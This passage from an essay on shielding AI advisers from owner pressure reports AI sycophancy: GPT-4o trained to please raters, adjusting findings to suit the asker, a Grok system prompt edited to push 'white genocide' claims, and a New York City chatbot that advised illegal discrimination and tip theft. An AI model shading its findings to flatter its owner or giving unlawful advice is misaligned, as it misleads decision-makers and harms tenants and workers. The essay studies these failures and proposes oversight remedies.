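The objection is that the owner can keep the protected system for its work and ask a friendlier one for advice, and so get the full 10 without the annoyance. He can't do this when the finding is part of the work. If a retailer's system forecasts falling sales and therefore orders less stock, a manager who wants the orders has to accept the forecast or override it openly. But a president who asks a system whether an invasion will succeed can ignore the reply and still use the same system to plan the supply lines.

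**A checked record of accuracy may earn trust.** The custodian could save every forecast, score it once the result is known and show the owner the scores. Similar feedback helped people judge AI assistants in experiments, but a convincing record takes a long time to build. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 65%, then after 20 forecasts each they would typically differ by only three correct answers, which could easily be luck. After 200 each, they would typically differ by 30, which would almost certainly not be luck. A shop that forecasts weekly sales for several products reaches 200 within a year, but a head of government may decide whether to go to war only once in a career. The owner may also doubt, perhaps rightly, that an adviser who forecasts shipping costs well can predict what foreign leaders will do.

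**An owner who knows that he will be tempted later could bind himself now** by agreeing to protect the adviser and to hear its findings before any large decision. After its April mistake, OpenAI made a modest promise of this kind, to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when tests with users look good. OpenAI made that promise to itself and can revoke it, so an owner who wanted a firmer commitment would have to give the custodian a contract or charter that he could not cancel alone.

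Even a firm commitment covers only what a custodian can observe. It can guarantee that the report arrives, and perhaps that someone reads it aloud at a meeting, but the owner can still ask another model the same question in private and believe that model instead. This may be the most serious objection to any scheme for protecting an AI adviser, because consulting a second model costs almost nothing and does not have to appear in the official record.

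Private consultation might reduce the protected adviser's influence without ending it. In the forecasting experiment, participants gave the enterprise AI about 43% less weight when they also saw the personal AI's advice. In the invented example, the same proportional cut would mean the principal heeded about 51% of the protected adviser's reports instead of 90%. That is still above 38%, so the protection would do more good than harm. This comparison is rough because the experiment's estimates were uncertain and its participants had no stake in which forecast was right. An owner who consults a second model because he dislikes the first would probably give the first much less weight.

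If common standards required every available model to be truthful, the owner would gain little by switching, since there may be no flattering alternative. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed similar standards, along with institutions to judge whether AI systems meet them. They also warned that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

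American policy since then shows why they worried. In July 2025 Trump signed the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. The second requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can show that it is open about such judgments by disclosing its system prompt or test results.

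Read literally, these rules would help a candid adviser, because a model that altered its account of an election to please the president would break both of them. But the order also gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of ideology, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that label. At the signing, Trump complained of "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The agencies that buy the models also decide whether the models comply. If an agency cancels a contract over a breach that the supplier has had time to correct, the supplier pays for the system's removal.

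A supplier in that position has a reason to guess which answers the customer would call ideological, much as Pillar's analysts guessed what their superiors wanted to hear. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned early on that such a vague standard works as a constant threat and that companies will do more than it requires. An opinion piece in The New Republic cites this warning and claims that this is now happening. The claim is plausible but hard to confirm, because companies seldom announce that they have softened a model's answers to keep a contract.

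A better standard would leave the judging to someone other than the customer, but it still wouldn't cover every model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, where independent advice may matter most. An owner with a few engineers could also download a freely available model and train it to agree with him.

**An outside audience can make advice harder to ignore.** The owner would have to explain to a legislature or a board why he was acting against a finding. Such an audience can also tempt him to interfere. This may have happened with America.gov, where the chatbot stopped answering questions about the 2020 election the day after the president's opponents began quoting it. A protected adviser would keep the benefit of an outside audience with less of this danger, because the owner could not change its findings. He could still ask it fewer questions or fight the protection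 itself.

Where secrecy rules out an audience, the owner could have a duty to record his reasons whenever he departs from a finding, for an inspector or a court to read later. This is a lighter burden than obeying the adviser, and it might make him think. But a second model can write a page of respectable objections to any report in seconds, and an inspector would have trouble telling whether they had influenced the owner or were added after he had decided. The duty would work better if he had to state in advance what result would show that he was wrong. The inspector could then check his judgement against events, as the custodian checks the adviser's.

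### Close in service, protected in its findings

Human advisers who work closely with a principal tend to want things from him, such as promotion, praise or a place in his circle. An AI system has no career, so in theory it could sit in on every meeting without any pressure to please him. In practice, its training can create that pressure, as a salary does for a human adviser. The thumbs-up signal in the April update rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing the people who judged it, and Prendergast's manager made her employee a yes-man in much the same way. An adviser trained on its owner's ratings would drift towards his opinions even if he never asked it to.

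The custodian could let the owner's ratings affect the length, tone and order of topics in reports, but not the probabilities or the choice of evidence. Betts made the same distinction for human analysts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and the company's later models let people choose a tone.

It is less clear that training can keep tone and findings apart. OpenAI found that a model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Yet a close adviser is useful because it remembers its owner. One possible design, which none of these companies is known to have tried, would split the job between two systems. The first would see the files and the question but nothing about the owner's opinions, and would write the finding with its probabilities. The second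 would know the owner well and explain the finding to him. The custodian would keep the original finding and check that the owner took the same probabilities from the explanation.

The owner's question could still reveal what they hope to hear. "How can we make this merger work?" reveals more than "What will happen if we merge?", and a system trained to be helpful may adjust its answer to suit. For a few cents more, the custodian could have the first system answer several neutral versions of each question and report any large difference between the answers.

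Control of the instructions matters just as much. In May 2025 one employee of Musk's company added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot repeated such claims in public before the company disabled the change. Since one employee could do that to a product with millions of users, a custodian would need at least two people to approve every change and a log that the owner can read. Platformer's column on GPT-5 recommended that companies show people which model is answering them and give several months' notice before withdrawing one. Both proposals would suit a protected adviser, because an owner can't judge the adviser's record of accuracy if the underlying system keeps changing. These precautions would not reveal a slant that the developer had introduced during training.

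Protection must also leave some way to remove an adviser that gives bad advice. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, and journalists found it advising landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and telling employers that they could take workers' tips, but the city kept it. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and complained that it cost around half a million dollars, and Vice's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reports that it soon disappeared. A custodian who scored its answers against the city's own laws could have removed it two years earlier. The custodian could also have used that test to refuse an owner who wanted to remove an accurate adviser because its advice was unwelcome.
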